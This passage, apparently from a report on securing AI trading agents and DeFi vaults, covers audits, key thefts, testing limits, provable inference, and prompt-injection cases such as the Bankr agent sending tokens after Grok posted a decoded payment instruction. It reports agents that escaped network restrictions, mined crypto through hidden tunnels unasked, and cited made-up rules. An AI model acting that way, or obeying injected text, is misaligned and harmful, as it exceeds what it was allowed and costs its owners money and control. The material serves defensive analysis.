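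A third kind of failure is a dangerous dependency, meaning outside software or data that the audited code relies on. THORChain, another exchange between blockchains, lost about 10 million dollars from one of its vaults in May 2026. It attributes the loss not to a contract bug but to an attack on threshold signing, in which several computers each hold a share of a key and sign together. THORChain had commissioned a replacement for its signing scheme in November 2025 but kept the old one running until the new one was ready. QuillAudits adds that the signing library was three years behind on security releases and was last audited before this class of weakness became public in 2023. QuillAudits sells audits, but others can check that the library was outdated.

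A protocol can lose money even when its code works as its developers intended, because an attacker can distort the market around it. In 28 of the incidents that Zhou and colleagues collected, an attacker manipulated an on-chain price that a protocol relied on. PancakeBunny, a yield protocol, lost 45 million dollars this way on 19 May 2021. Within two weeks, attackers had exploited three copies of it in similar ways. The example vault's reference price exposes it to the same kind of attack.

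Finally, a thief may steal the keys or take over the servers, and the contracts then carry out the thief's instructions as designed. The largest known crypto theft was of this kind, although the victim was a centralised exchange, not a DeFi protocol. On 29 October 2026, attackers took about 6.34 billion dollars from Binance's hot wallets, whose keys are kept on connected computers. That was roughly four times the previous record, the 1.5 billion taken from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, according to The Block's *Binance*. The National's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026) reports that the attackers got in through fake recruitment interviews, malicious software and compromised internal AI tools.

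An autonomous agent's key is always hot in this sense, because the agent has to sign at any hour without a person. Auditing the agent's contracts doesn't make the key less likely to be stolen, but good contracts reduce what a thief can do with it.

### The Chainflip theft of November 2026

Chainflip's worst loss of 2026 came five months after the misdirected swap and involved no known flaw in a smart contract. The exchange keeps its money in vaults on several blockchains. Up to 150 validators, the computers that run its network, each hold a share of the signing key, and 100 of them must take part to move money. Splitting the key this way was less safe than it looked, because all the validators ran the same software and one flaw in it could expose many shares at once.

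Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the theft as follows, though some steps remain unconfirmed. The attacker registered a new validator on 20 November with the minimum stake of 20,500 FLIP, Chainflip's own token, worth very roughly $10,000 at the time. The account never joined the active validators, but they accepted connections from it because it was registered. The attacker then used a memory-safety flaw in a third-party networking library to run code on validators' machines and copy their key shares. With enough shares, the attacker could produce valid signatures that Chainflip's network had never requested.

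| Time (UTC), 21 November | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:41 | The attacker takes 122.86 bitcoin from the Bitcoin vault |
| 06:49 | A monitor posts a warning to an internal channel |
| 07:11 | The attacker takes ether and stablecoins from the Ethereum vault |
| 07:19 | The monitor posts a second warning, after the attacker has swapped the stablecoins for ether and sent it to a mixing service |
| 07:41 | A team member raises the alarm |
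| 07:53 | The first responder is online |
| 08:10 | Chainflip's governance proposes a forced change of keys |
| 08:22 | The new keys are active |
| 08:31 | Swaps, deposits and withdrawals have stopped |

The monitor worked, but nobody acted on its warnings. Chainflip was still evaluating it and had not connected it to the staff alert system because it had produced false positives. A person raised the alarm 52 minutes after the first warning.

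The first warning came 22 minutes before the theft from the Ethereum vault, and changing the keys took less than 12 minutes once somebody had proposed it. A team that reacted within ten minutes of the warning could perhaps have saved the $4.86 million in that vault, provided the attacker could not have copied the new key shares as well.

The theft itself also included a much clearer warning sign. Each Chainflip withdrawal on Ethereum carries a serial number, which normally increases by one. The attacker's transaction carried a 39-digit number when the count stood at around 315,000. The Block's *Chainflip's FLIP drops 34% after attacker drains $4.86 million from vault* (2026) cites an analysis by the data firm Bitquery, which found that this was the only one of 299,677 signatures since 2023 to break the sequence. A contract that accepted only the next number would have rejected the transaction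 as sent, but this rule would not have been a reliable defence, because somebody with the key could have supplied the expected number.

The early figure of 4.86 million dollars covered only the Ethereum vault. A day later, The Block's *Chainflip's losses climb to $12 million after protocol discloses 122.9 BTC theft* (2026) added the bitcoin and put the loss at about 12 million dollars. It described a further transfer of about 10.5 bitcoin as a likely attempt by Chainflip to protect its funds. Chainflip's report lists that transfer as stolen, which brings the total to 133.34 bitcoin, 520.22 ether and about 4 million dollars in stablecoins. Chainflip values this at 12.6 million dollars and says it was effectively everything in the two vaults.

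The timing of that last transfer is worrying because The Block puts it at 11:24 UTC, nearly three hours after Chainflip had changed its keys and stopped withdrawals. The Block says the coins were at an earlier vault address, which the old key presumably still controlled. Chainflip could pause its own protocol but not the Bitcoin network, which accepts any transfer with a valid signature.

Chainflip also lost about $736,000 in September 2026, when an attacker exploited a flaw in how it processed transactions on the Tron blockchain. The protocol had three quite different failures in six months. The theft of key shares cost about 17 times as much as the processing flaw, while the faulty upgrade misdirected a single swap. An owner who spent the whole security budget on contract audits would have protected the wrong part of the system.

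Chainflip's Ethereum vault paid out its whole liquid balance in one transaction because the signature was valid. In the example vault, the limits on venues, recipients and slippage would restrict a thief with the agent's key to 20,000 dollars a day, as long as prices were correct. A thief with the owner's key could do far more, although the two-day delay before limits can be loosened would give depositors some time to notice.

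### Why audits may age faster now

An audit reflects what reviewers could find with the tools available at the time. Deployed code may stay in use for years while attackers' tools improve, so an unchanged contract can become less safe.

Anthropic's *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits*, published in December 2025, tried to measure in dollars how much AI agents could steal from smart contracts. The researchers collected 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They gave agents private copies of the blockchains as they stood before each attack, so no real funds were at risk. Together, ten models produced working exploits for 207 of the contracts, or 51%. Many of the original attacks were probably in the models' training data, so the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts attacked after March 2025. Agents exploited 19 of these, for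 a simulated $4.6 million.

The researchers then had agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 examine 2,849 recently deployed BNB Smart Chain contracts with no known flaws, again in simulation. Both found the same two new flaws. In one contract, a function that should only have calculated users' rewards could also change balances. In the other, which launched tokens for customers, the code did not properly check who was entitled to collect trading fees. A real attacker independently exploited the second flaw four days after the agents found it and took about $1,000.

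The two flaws were worth $3,694 in the simulation, and GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract, leaving a profit of only $218. But most of the cost went on contracts where the agent found nothing, and it falls as models become cheaper and better at choosing which contracts to search. The contracts were new and mostly small, so the low hit rate is weak evidence of how an audited vault with $10 million would fare.

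Audits are worth repeating whether or not that first search made money. In Dedaub's tests, the median agent's detection rate for serious bugs in Solidity contracts nearly doubled in about four months. A contract that passed review in June therefore faced better automated searches by October, even if its code had not changed.

Old contracts are especially exposed because their developers may have stopped looking at them. An attacker took about 1.34 million dollars from a phased-out program of the exchange Raydium, according to a summary on the Bitcoin News page. Copies of other people's code are also at risk. The last attack on copies of PancakeBunny's code came two weeks after the PancakeBunny theft, and Zhou and colleagues inferred from this gap that attackers did not yet have automatic tools for finding similar targets. Checking every copy on the day of the first theft would now be affordable,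 at a dollar or two per contract.

The risk also extends beyond contracts. After the THORChain theft, Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the wallet maker Ledger, warned that AI-assisted bug finding may be making validator systems easier to compromise, according to Yellow's *Ledger CTO Flags MPC Risk After THORChain's $10.8M Vault Hit*. The Chainflip theft six months later is consistent with his warning but is not evidence that AI found the flaw.

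However, the wave of AI-driven thefts that such results seemed to predict has not clearly arrived yet. The largest loss of 2026 began with fake job interviews, and the eight April attacks that BlockSec reported included stolen keys and a badly configured oracle as well as flaws in code. When Peng and colleagues tested agents without hints, the agents also failed to reproduce any recent attack.

This is a good reason to doubt the most alarming forecasts, but it is weaker than it looks because a blockchain does not record whether an attacker used AI. Cheap automated searches would also tend to produce many small thefts before large ones, and the second quarter of 2026 set a record for the number of exploits. That record could equally reflect more protocols or better counting.

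The price matters more than the uncertainty to the owner of the example vault. Scanning 10,000 lines of code every month would cost less than 300 dollars a year at the price Mansouri reported for a single prompt to a leading model, though checking the alarms would also take time. A human audit is too expensive to repeat monthly and makes more sense after an upgrade, a change in a dependency or a theft from a protocol with similar code. These reviews could have stopped the Chainflip attacker only if they had covered the networking library and the machines that held the keys.

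## What an audit can and cannot establish about the model's decisions

More frequent reviews keep an audit up to date, but they do not extend it to the model that decides what to buy. Auditors can sometimes prove that a contract obeys a rule for every request it could receive. That proof covers the agent's requests whether the model's decision was good, bad or dictated by an attacker, but nobody can prove in the same way that the model will decide well.

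Proving an invariant means showing that, for every state of the vault and every request from the agent, if the invariant holds before the contract processes the request, it also holds afterward. The proof does not depend on how the model chose the request. The matching claim about the model would be that it makes a good decision for every input. But an input can be any combination of prices, messages, web pages and stored memories, and nobody has an exact definition of a good decision. Profit alone cannot define one, because a sensible purchase of ether can still lose money.

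### A limit that holds for every output

The slippage rule on the example vault shows how such a proof works. Whatever swap the agent requests, the contract calculates a minimum output from the reference price and reverts the swap if the exchange pays less. A reverted swap loses nothing except the fee. A completed swap moves at most 200,000 dollars and loses at most 0.5% of that, or 1,000 dollars. The contract completes at most 20 swaps a day, so the most the vault can lose to slippage in a day is

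20 × 200,000 × 0.005 = 20,000 dollars.

Every request ends in one of these two ways, so the auditors do not have to sample the model's trades or know anything about the model. They do have to check that the contract sets the minimum itself, because an agent that can choose the minimum can set it to zero.

According to Rekt's *Blockchain Security Brief*, a vault operator swapped $3.71 million in assets with slippage protection effectively off. The order went through pools that held almost no money, and the vault got back $112,000. Nothing in Rekt's account suggests that an AI agent was involved, but an agent with the same freedom could have sent the same order. A 0.5% slippage limit with a correct reference price would have capped the loss at $18,550, and in pools that small the swap would have failed.

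### Losses inside the limits

The 20,000-dollar figure covers only one kind of loss. The example vault could lose far more without the agent breaking any of its four limits.

| Source of loss | Possible size in the example | A further rule that would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The reference price for ether is 10% too high | About 364,000 dollars a day | Refuse trades when two independent oracles disagree |
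| An approved venue fails | Up to 10 million dollars, if the agent has deposited everything there | Cap the share of the vault at any one venue |
| The agent takes a bad but permitted position | 2 million dollars, if the whole vault is in ether and ether falls 20% | Cap the share in volatile tokens |
| The agent loses the full slippage allowance every day | 7.3 million dollars in a year | Cap the total loss over a longer period |

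The limits restrict each transaction but not the resulting position, so the agent could put the whole vault into one venue or one token in two and a half days. As the last row shows, the agent could also lose 73% of the vault in a year without an attacker, by repeatedly swapping the same money back and forth at the worst permitted price.

A wrong price at a venue can lose the vault money even if the vault's own oracle is correct. On 16 February 2026, a misconfigured oracle left Moonwell, one of the two lending services that Mamo uses, with about $1.78 million in bad debt, according to BlockSec's *Weekly Web3 Security Incident Roundup* (2026). An agent lending there could have kept to every limit on its trades and still been exposed to that loss.

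The other rules in the table can also be proved, at least in part. With a 40% cap per venue, the agent could never deposit enough in one venue to lose more than about $4 million if that venue failed. But the contract can enforce a cap like this only when the agent trades. If ether's price doubles overnight, its share of the vault rises without any transaction for the contract to reject.

An agent can stay within every cap and still invest badly. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for AI agents, explicitly classes a poor decision that complies with policy as a reliability issue, not a security violation. That is a reasonable way to divide work between engineers, but depositors lose the same money in either case. They should therefore read "secure" in an audit report as a claim about the rules that constrain the agent, not about how well it will invest.

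### What 3,000 clean tests show

Testing can address some of what the contract rules leave open. Suppose testers give the agent 3,000 market situations, drawn independently from the conditions it will meet in use, and find no bad decision. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^3000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

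(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001, or 0.1% per decision.

If the agent passes all 3,000 tests, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper bound on its failure rate of 3 divided by 3,000, or 0.1%. At 20 decisions a day, the agent makes 7,300 a year, so a 0.1% failure rate would mean about 7 failures. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests do not rule out 7 failures a year.

Getting much stronger assurance this way takes many more tests. Lowering the bound to one expected failure a year takes about 21,900 clean tests. Testers would need about 2.2 million to be 95% confident that the chance of any failure in a year is below 1%. That is nearly 300 years of decisions at the agent's normal pace. They can run simulations faster, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulator is. Some agents also decide far more often. At DX Terminal Pro's rate of 12 to 15 runs an hour,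 a single vault makes 7,300 decisions in less than a month.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, which is hard to arrange. If testers take 30 situations from each of 100 trading days, and the agent tends to get a whole day right or wrong, they have closer to 100 independent tests than 3,000. The upper bound is then about 3%, or 215 failures a year.

Contract-enforced limits cap the losses from some failures. With these limits, seven badly priced swaps in a year lose the example vault at most 7,000 dollars to slippage, whereas one failure might otherwise empty it. A moderately reliable model behind strict limits is therefore safer than its failure rate alone suggests, but only against the losses that the limits cover.

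### Deciding what counts as a failure

Testers can easily score some mistakes, such as a payment to the wrong address or a misplaced decimal point, but investment judgement is much harder to score. If an agent truly beats a simple benchmark by 2% a year on average, but the gap varies by 10% from year to year, it would need about 68 years of results to have an even chance of passing an ordinary one-sided 95% test of skill. Depositors can therefore learn very little about the quality of the agent's decisions from a few months of profits or losses.

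The tests before DX Terminal Pro's launch avoided this problem by checking the model's stated reasoning for faults, regardless of what the trade earned. Testing by Barton and colleagues led to a large improvement, but 3% of sell decisions still cited rules the model had made up, which is a high rate for a program that acts without supervision. If the example agent made this mistake at the same rate and half its decisions were sales, about 110 sales a year would cite a nonexistent rule. The 3% also covers only one kind of fault, which the team knew to look for.

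Agents sometimes fail in ways that nobody has thought to test. Marino and Juels cite a case in which Alibaba researchers found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Test trades would not have revealed this. Marino and Juels recommend testing what agents can do with blockchains before release. This would cover more than test trades do, but testers would still have to choose which abilities to look for.

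### Prompt injection and other changes after the test

A test result applies to the population of inputs that the testers sampled, but an attacker does not draw inputs from it at random. Suppose one ordinary input in a million would make the agent send money to the wrong place. A run of 3,000 tests would miss this flaw 99.7% of the time. An attacker who finds such an input can send it repeatedly, and the agent will fail every time.

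Prompt injection makes this a practical concern because a language model reads the owner's instructions, market data, web pages and strangers' messages as one stream of text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, compares this with older security problems. Databases once had a similar weakness, which developers addressed by sending commands and user data separately. For a language model, developers can label text as data and train the model to ignore instructions inside it, but the label is just more text for the model to interpret, and persistent attackers have repeatedly found ways around it.

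Removing the randomness from the model's answers does not solve this, because a model that always gives the same answer to the same input may still give a harmful answer to a slightly different one. Filters that search for suspicious phrases are also weak, since an attacker can encode the message. A blanket ban on outside instructions would break legitimate tasks, because an agent has to follow some outside text, such as documentation on how to call a service.

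An attacker may not need to give the agent an instruction. QuillAudits describes an attack in which someone trades to create a misleading pattern, and the agent takes a large position because of it. Every price in the feed is accurate, so checking the oracle would not reveal the attack. QuillAudits gives no real example, but people have long used artificial market activity to mislead trading programs, and there is little reason to think language models are immune.

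Markets also change without any attacker. A test set drawn from calm months contains few cases of a stablecoin losing its value or a lending protocol running out of cash. Testers can add such cases, but only for the crises they think of.

The agent may change between testing and trading. The tested system consists of the model, prompt, tools and memory, and a change to any of them may change the agent's decisions. In DX Terminal Pro, moving one sentence within the prompt changed what the model focused on. An operator can freeze the prompt and rerun the tests after each edit, but memory is harder to freeze because the agent adds to it in ordinary use. QuillAudits warns that an attacker can plant a false belief in one session that the agent acts on many sessions later. A test that starts with an empty memory would miss this attack.

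Attestation, signed evidence from hardware about which program is running, can help show that nobody has replaced the tested program. But *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes that attestation cannot directly establish semantic integrity, which is roughly whether the agent is still acting on its user's intent. A hijacked agent may still be running the tested program.

### Proofs about the model itself

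Formal verification can prove some facts about a neural network. Many networks consist of units that either pass a number on or output zero. Once a solver fixes which units are passing numbers on, the network reduces to linear arithmetic, and the solver can check whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. A network with n such units has up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Solvers can rule out most of these patterns in bulk, so exact proofs are feasible for networks with hundreds or sometimes thousands of units.

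Faster methods calculate a range of possible values for each unit instead of checking the patterns. They work on much larger image classifiers, where they are usually used to show that tiny changes to a particular image don't change its label. But the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, and in a deep network they often become too wide to prove anything.

A proof like this might be worthwhile for a small trading network with numerical inputs. It could show that the network never buys more ether when ether already makes up over 30% of the vault. Large language models are far too big for these methods. The one in DX Terminal Pro has 235 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Even unlimited computing power would not be enough, because somebody would first have to define mathematically which messages are attacks and which trades are mistakes.

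QuillAudits mentions a way around the problem: assume the model might output anything, and verify the fixed program around it. This could show that no transaction reaches the signer without passing the limit checks. It applies the kind of proof that auditors use for contracts to the operator's software and, like those proofs, cannot show whether a trade is wise.

### The Bankr incidents of May 2026

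Two incidents at Bankr, a trading service, show how hard it can be to establish what went wrong when a model has authority to spend. Bankr's users write instructions in plain language, and an AI agent carries them out. The service automatically creates a wallet for every account on the social network X that interacts with it. Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an X account and so had a wallet.

On 4 May, an attacker got Grok to decode a message and publicly post the result, which contained a payment instruction. Bankr's agent carried out the instruction, sending 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet to the attacker. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* values the tokens at close to $174,000 at the time, and other estimates range from $150,000 to $200,000. The attacker had reportedly given the wallet a membership token beforehand, which unlocked its full transfer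 powers. No smart contract malfunctioned, and by these accounts nobody stole a key.

An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored replies from Grok to stop one model from passing instructions to another. The developers left this block out when they rewrote the agent. Tests on the old version would have given accurate results, but those results would not have applied to the rewritten agent.

No technical control limited the loss. About 80% of the money was later returned, but the DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, says the attacker offered to return it only after the community had obtained his personal details. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* argues that recipient allowlists, spending limits or human confirmation could have changed the outcome, and notes that Bankr's documentation describes such allowlists. But Bankr's founder says nobody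 at xAI administered the wallet, and optional controls do little when no one is managing the wallet.

The details of the limits also matter. In the example vault, the recipient rule would have blocked the payment, but the $200,000 per-transaction cap would not have, since none of these estimates puts the tokens' value above that amount.

The second incident is less clear. On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) puts the loss at $170,000 or more. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) describes the total as unconfirmed and reports that three addresses linked to the attacker held $440,000.

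Both outlets cite Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, who attributed the theft to misplaced trust between Grok and Bankr's agent. However, in the post that The Merkle reproduces, Yu credits this explanation to a reply from Bankr's bot. An automated reply is poor evidence about the cause of a theft, and the resemblance to the incident two weeks earlier may have made the explanation seem more convincing than it was.

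Stolen keys seem the more likely explanation, though the public evidence is not conclusive. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, saw no sign that anyone else had logged into his Bankr account. Bankr told affected users to abandon their wallets and create new ones on a clean device, which would be an odd response if a misleading prompt were the only cause. QuillAudits' *The Quill Sentinel May 2026* (2026) lists a 170,000-dollar loss at Bankr among the month's key compromises. It gives no date, but the amount and classification fit the second incident better than the first.

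Bankr responded by stopping all swaps, transfers and token launches on its service, and promised to reimburse the victims. The halt would have prevented further theft through the agent, but not by a thief who had copied the keys and could move money directly, which is presumably why Bankr also urged victims to transfer their remaining funds. If copied keys were the cause, better defences against prompt injection would have made no difference. A smart-account rule limiting who could receive funds would have helped in either case, as long as the thief did not control the key that changes the rules.

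### Treating the model as untrusted

The first Bankr incident supports the central recommendation of *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which is to treat the model as an untrusted component. Operating systems treat ordinary programs this way, letting a program request anything while a small trusted part of the system decides what to allow. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that in agents, by contrast, the model is often central to the trusted part, even though its behaviour is probabilistic and hard to interpret. Allen and colleagues also expect defences inside the model to become inadequate as agents gain autonomy.

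In the example vault, the smart account does the trusted checking. If the owner removes a venue from the approved list and changes nothing else, the contract still rejects every transaction it rejected before. Changing the prompt or retraining the model offers no such guarantee. Either may fix one kind of mistake and introduce another, so testers have to start again.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that a better model, or a second model that checks the first, can greatly reduce the number of successful attacks. If a checking model caught nine in ten of the first model's failures, the 7 failures a year that the tests could not rule out would become fewer than one. But a checking model helps much less if both models fail on the same inputs, and an attacker can search for such inputs. The checking model also has no formal specification, so nobody can prove that it applies the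 intended policy.

A more serious objection is that a capable model may break out of whatever system surrounds it. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got around their network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages, then broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the restrictions were incomplete, since the package service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf. That is true of this incident, but the reply is convenient because one can describe almost any escape as a flaw in the implementation.

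A smart account is easier to defend against this objection than a shared server. It is a small program with one purpose, anyone can read it, and auditors can prove that it follows specific rules. The weak points are outside the program, above all in the machine that holds the owner's key.

The evidence for this approach is suggestive, not experimental. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven real attacks on agents and argues that established security principles could have prevented them, but it does not compare losses between systems that follow those principles and systems that do not.

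### What narrow permissions cost

A contract can enforce only rules that someone has written in precise terms. The owner of the example vault may want the agent to "avoid unnecessary risk", but the contract's rule has to be something like "hold no more than 30% in ether". An agent could obey this rule and still buy ether when a cautious manager would wait. Researchers are developing ways to translate instructions into formal policies, but ordinary language is too ambiguous for anyone to verify fully that a policy matches the owner's intention.

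Tighter limits also restrict good decisions. Cutting the cap from 200,000 to 20,000 dollars per transaction would reduce the maximum slippage loss to 2,000 dollars a day, but moving the whole vault would take 25 days instead of two and a half.

Even the original cap can be costly in a crash. Suppose the vault holds 10 million dollars, all in ether, and the agent correctly predicts that the price will fall 10% a day. It sells 4 million dollars' worth on the first day before the price drops, and the remaining 6 million shrinks to 5.4 million. It sells another 4 million on the second day, and the last 1.4 million shrinks to 1.26 million. Without the cap, the agent could have sold everything on the first day and saved depositors 740,000 dollars. The owner could allow larger trades out of volatile tokens than into them, but a hijacked agent could then also sell faster, at prices that depend on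 the same oracle.

Asking a person to approve unusual trades brings back some flexibility, but it slows trading and takes up the person's attention. Somebody who had to approve all 7,300 decisions a year would probably stop reading them, so their approval would no longer be a safeguard. Approval makes more sense for the few requests that fall outside the normal limits, provided the owner can wait for an answer.

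The lack of assurance about the model hardly matters when an agent's powers are as narrow as those of Mamo's backend. But a short fixed program that compares interest rates could divide money between two lending services in much the same way, and auditors could review the whole program.

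## Proving which model ran

When an agent has wider powers, depositors can at least ask whether the declared model, with the declared weights (the parameters it learned in training) and input, produced a given output. This is a narrower question than whether the agent will decide well. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) writes the claim as y = F(W, x, r), where y is the output, F the model's computation, W the weights, x the prompt and r the random seed that settles any chance choices of words. The provider has to commit to W in advance and must not choose r. This claim can be proved because every term in it has an exact definition, which "a good decision" lacks.

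Auditors need such evidence because an operator can switch to a cheaper model after the tests, and nothing on the ledger reveals the switch. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider can quietly save money, including using a smaller model at busy times, rounding weights more coarsely, skipping layers, shortening the context and reusing a cached answer to a similar request. Customers can't detect occasional substitutions like these from the text alone. An operator that rents its model from another company may also be a victim.

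The declared input has to include the operator's instructions, because a proof that covered only the weights would not reveal a change to the prompt.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof of inference (inference means running a trained model) takes four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that in practice fits only one set of weights.
2. It rewrites the model's computation as a circuit, a very long list of equations linking the prompt, the weights, the intermediate values and the output.
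3. After a run, a program called the prover commits to the intermediate values and shows that they satisfy the equations at random points, which it cannot choose.
4. A checker compares the proof with the commitment, the prompt and the output, without rerunning the model. "Zero-knowledge" means that the checker learns nothing else, such as the weights.

Random checks work well here because language models mostly multiply matrices. To test whether C = AB, a checker can pick a random vector v and compare Cv with A(Bv). For n × n matrices, this takes about 3n² multiplications instead of n³. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. Modern provers use more elaborate tests built on the same idea. Solberg puts the soundness error, roughly the chance that one attempt at cheating succeeds, at 2⁻¹⁰³.

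These proofs were impractical for large models until recently. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 text tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, handles about 110 text tokens a second on the same model with a single graphics processor (GPU), which is more than 5,000 times faster, though the two systems may have run on different hardware.

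| System and model | What one run of the prover covers | Proving time | Size of each proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | 24 requests of 1,024 text tokens | 223 seconds | 18.8 MB | 17 seconds |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion) | One request of 4,096 text tokens | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB | 19 seconds |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion) | One request of 16,384 text tokens | 398 seconds | 362 MB | 40 seconds |

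FlashProve averages about 9 seconds per request in batches of 24, so a single request may wait nearly four minutes for its proof. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary processing, plus 39 minutes to commit to the weights. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the runs they cover. Infobae also mentions Attestable, a company that reports 53 to 77 text tokens a second on a different model but has not published its code.

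The proofs are affordable for the example vault. Solberg calculates that the 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents, so proving all 7,300 decisions a year would cost about 470 dollars. With prompts four times as long, it would cost about 2,000 dollars.

Proof size is a bigger problem. Ideally, the smart account would check a short proof before letting a trade through, but Ethereum's node software normally won't relay an ordinary transaction larger than about 128 kilobytes. FlashProve's proofs are over 140 times that limit, and Sable's are over 1,000 times. Much smaller proofs exist, but not for models this large. *NanoZK* (2026) needs only 3.2 to 3.7 kilobytes for each part of a layer, but its tests only cover layers up to about the width of those in the smallest GPT-2, a model from 2019.

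A standard remedy is to generate a second proof, which can be much smaller, that the large proof passed its check. Solberg has built only part of this. For now, an off-chain program would have to check each proof and sign the result for the contract, and depositors would have to trust whoever runs that program. Anyone who kept a copy of the proof could still check it later.

Otherwise, depositors need to trust only the cryptography and the checking software. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's protocol secure in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but those guarantees do not cover the fast checker meant for everyday use. Sable's current proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the model's weights. The example agent would produce that many in under three years, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

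### Why honest runs can disagree

GPUs usually calculate with floating-point numbers, which they round after each step. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Starting from 100,000,000, adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 therefore gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. A GPU adds up thousands of numbers in an order that can depend on the chip, the software and how many other requests it is processing. The differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and everything it writes afterward may change too.

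FlashProve and Sable avoid this by proving an integer version of the model, in which every rounding step is fixed. But an operator who serves the ordinary version may be unable to prove an honest answer. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's integer model at every position. In Solberg's tests on Wikipedia text, the integer and original versions of Qwen2.5-32B agreed on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time.

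The operator should therefore serve the integer version, and the auditors should test that version. The loss of quality seems tolerable, since two other models that Solberg converted scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B also generated text for a single user about as fast as a standard compressed version. An agent could still trade differently after the conversion, even if exam scores are similar, so the auditors should not rely on tests of the original model.

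Song's approach keeps the ordinary model and checks random pieces of its computation, allowing for rounding error. If at least half of the computation is bad, the chance that 105 random checks all miss it is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so a cheating provider who tried 2⁶⁴ times would have only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of ever succeeding. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which also uses sampling, reports taking 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a run of Llama-2-7B, whereas a full proof with the older system zkLLM took 388 seconds.

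However, random checks are a poor fit for a trading agent. With Song's default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the generated text tokens with no guarantee of being caught. That may be acceptable for detecting a company that swaps in a cheaper model for whole requests, but changing one text token may be enough to turn an agent's "buy" into "sell".

### Optimistic schemes

An optimistic scheme accepts a result unless somebody successfully challenges it. *TAO* (2025) proposes a version in which the operator commits to the model, the input and the output, and a challenge window opens. If nobody objects before it closes, the result becomes final. A challenger who reruns the model and gets a different answer can start a dispute. The two sides then compare intermediate results to find a single operation on which they disagree. If each round halves the search, finding it among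 a million operations takes about 20 rounds. A contract can then judge that operation, and the loser pays a penalty.

Floating-point rounding could make an honest party lose such a dispute, so TAO ignores differences within a set tolerance. *Verde* (2025) instead fixes the order of the operations, so honest reruns match exactly. A tolerance is easier to use across different GPUs, but when a model is almost evenly split between buying and selling, both answers may fall within the tolerance.

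The trust assumption is that at least one honest party has the weights and the prompt, reruns the model in time and can get a challenge onto the chain. This rules out most closed models, whose customers never see the weights. Even with an open model, outsiders may have little reason to check, which *VeriLLM* (2025) calls the Verifier's Dilemma. At Solberg's speeds and GPU price, rerunning a 4,096-token request costs about 0.13 cents. A challenger who earns $100 for each fraud caught breaks even only if at least one result in about 77,000 is fraudulent, and the example agent would take more than ten years to make that many decisions.

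Depositors have a much stronger reason to check, because their money is at stake. Rerunning a year of the example agent's decisions would cost them less than 10 dollars in GPU time, if the operator gave them the weights and prompts. They could spend even less with *TOPLOC*, which stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal values for every 32 new text tokens. Anyone with the model can check these fingerprints much faster than the original run took, even on a different type of GPU.

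The main drawback is the delay. Optimistic rollups, blockchains that settle transactions through similar disputes, commonly allow about a week for challenges. A shorter window makes it easier for an attacker to keep challengers offline or congest the chain until the window closes.

A challenge cannot undo a completed swap, so the vault would have to delay each trade until its challenge window closed or take a deposit from the operator. The example agent can make 140 trades in a week, which could lose at most $140,000 to slippage at correct prices. A deposit of that size would cover those losses, but covering every possible loss would take $10 million, the vault's entire holdings.

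### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the server's owner cannot normally read or change. When the program starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the loaded code, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The signed measurement is called an attestation. A checker compares the measurement with the fingerprint of the audited program. That program must also check the model's weights against their published fingerprint before loading them, because an attestation of the code alone would not reveal a swapped model.

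An agent can also create its signing key inside the protected area and include the public key in the attestation. The smart account, or a service it relies on, then needs to check the attestation only when it registers the key. Later trades need only an ordinary signature, so this method adds much less delay than the others. It also works with floating-point models, since nobody has to reproduce the calculation.

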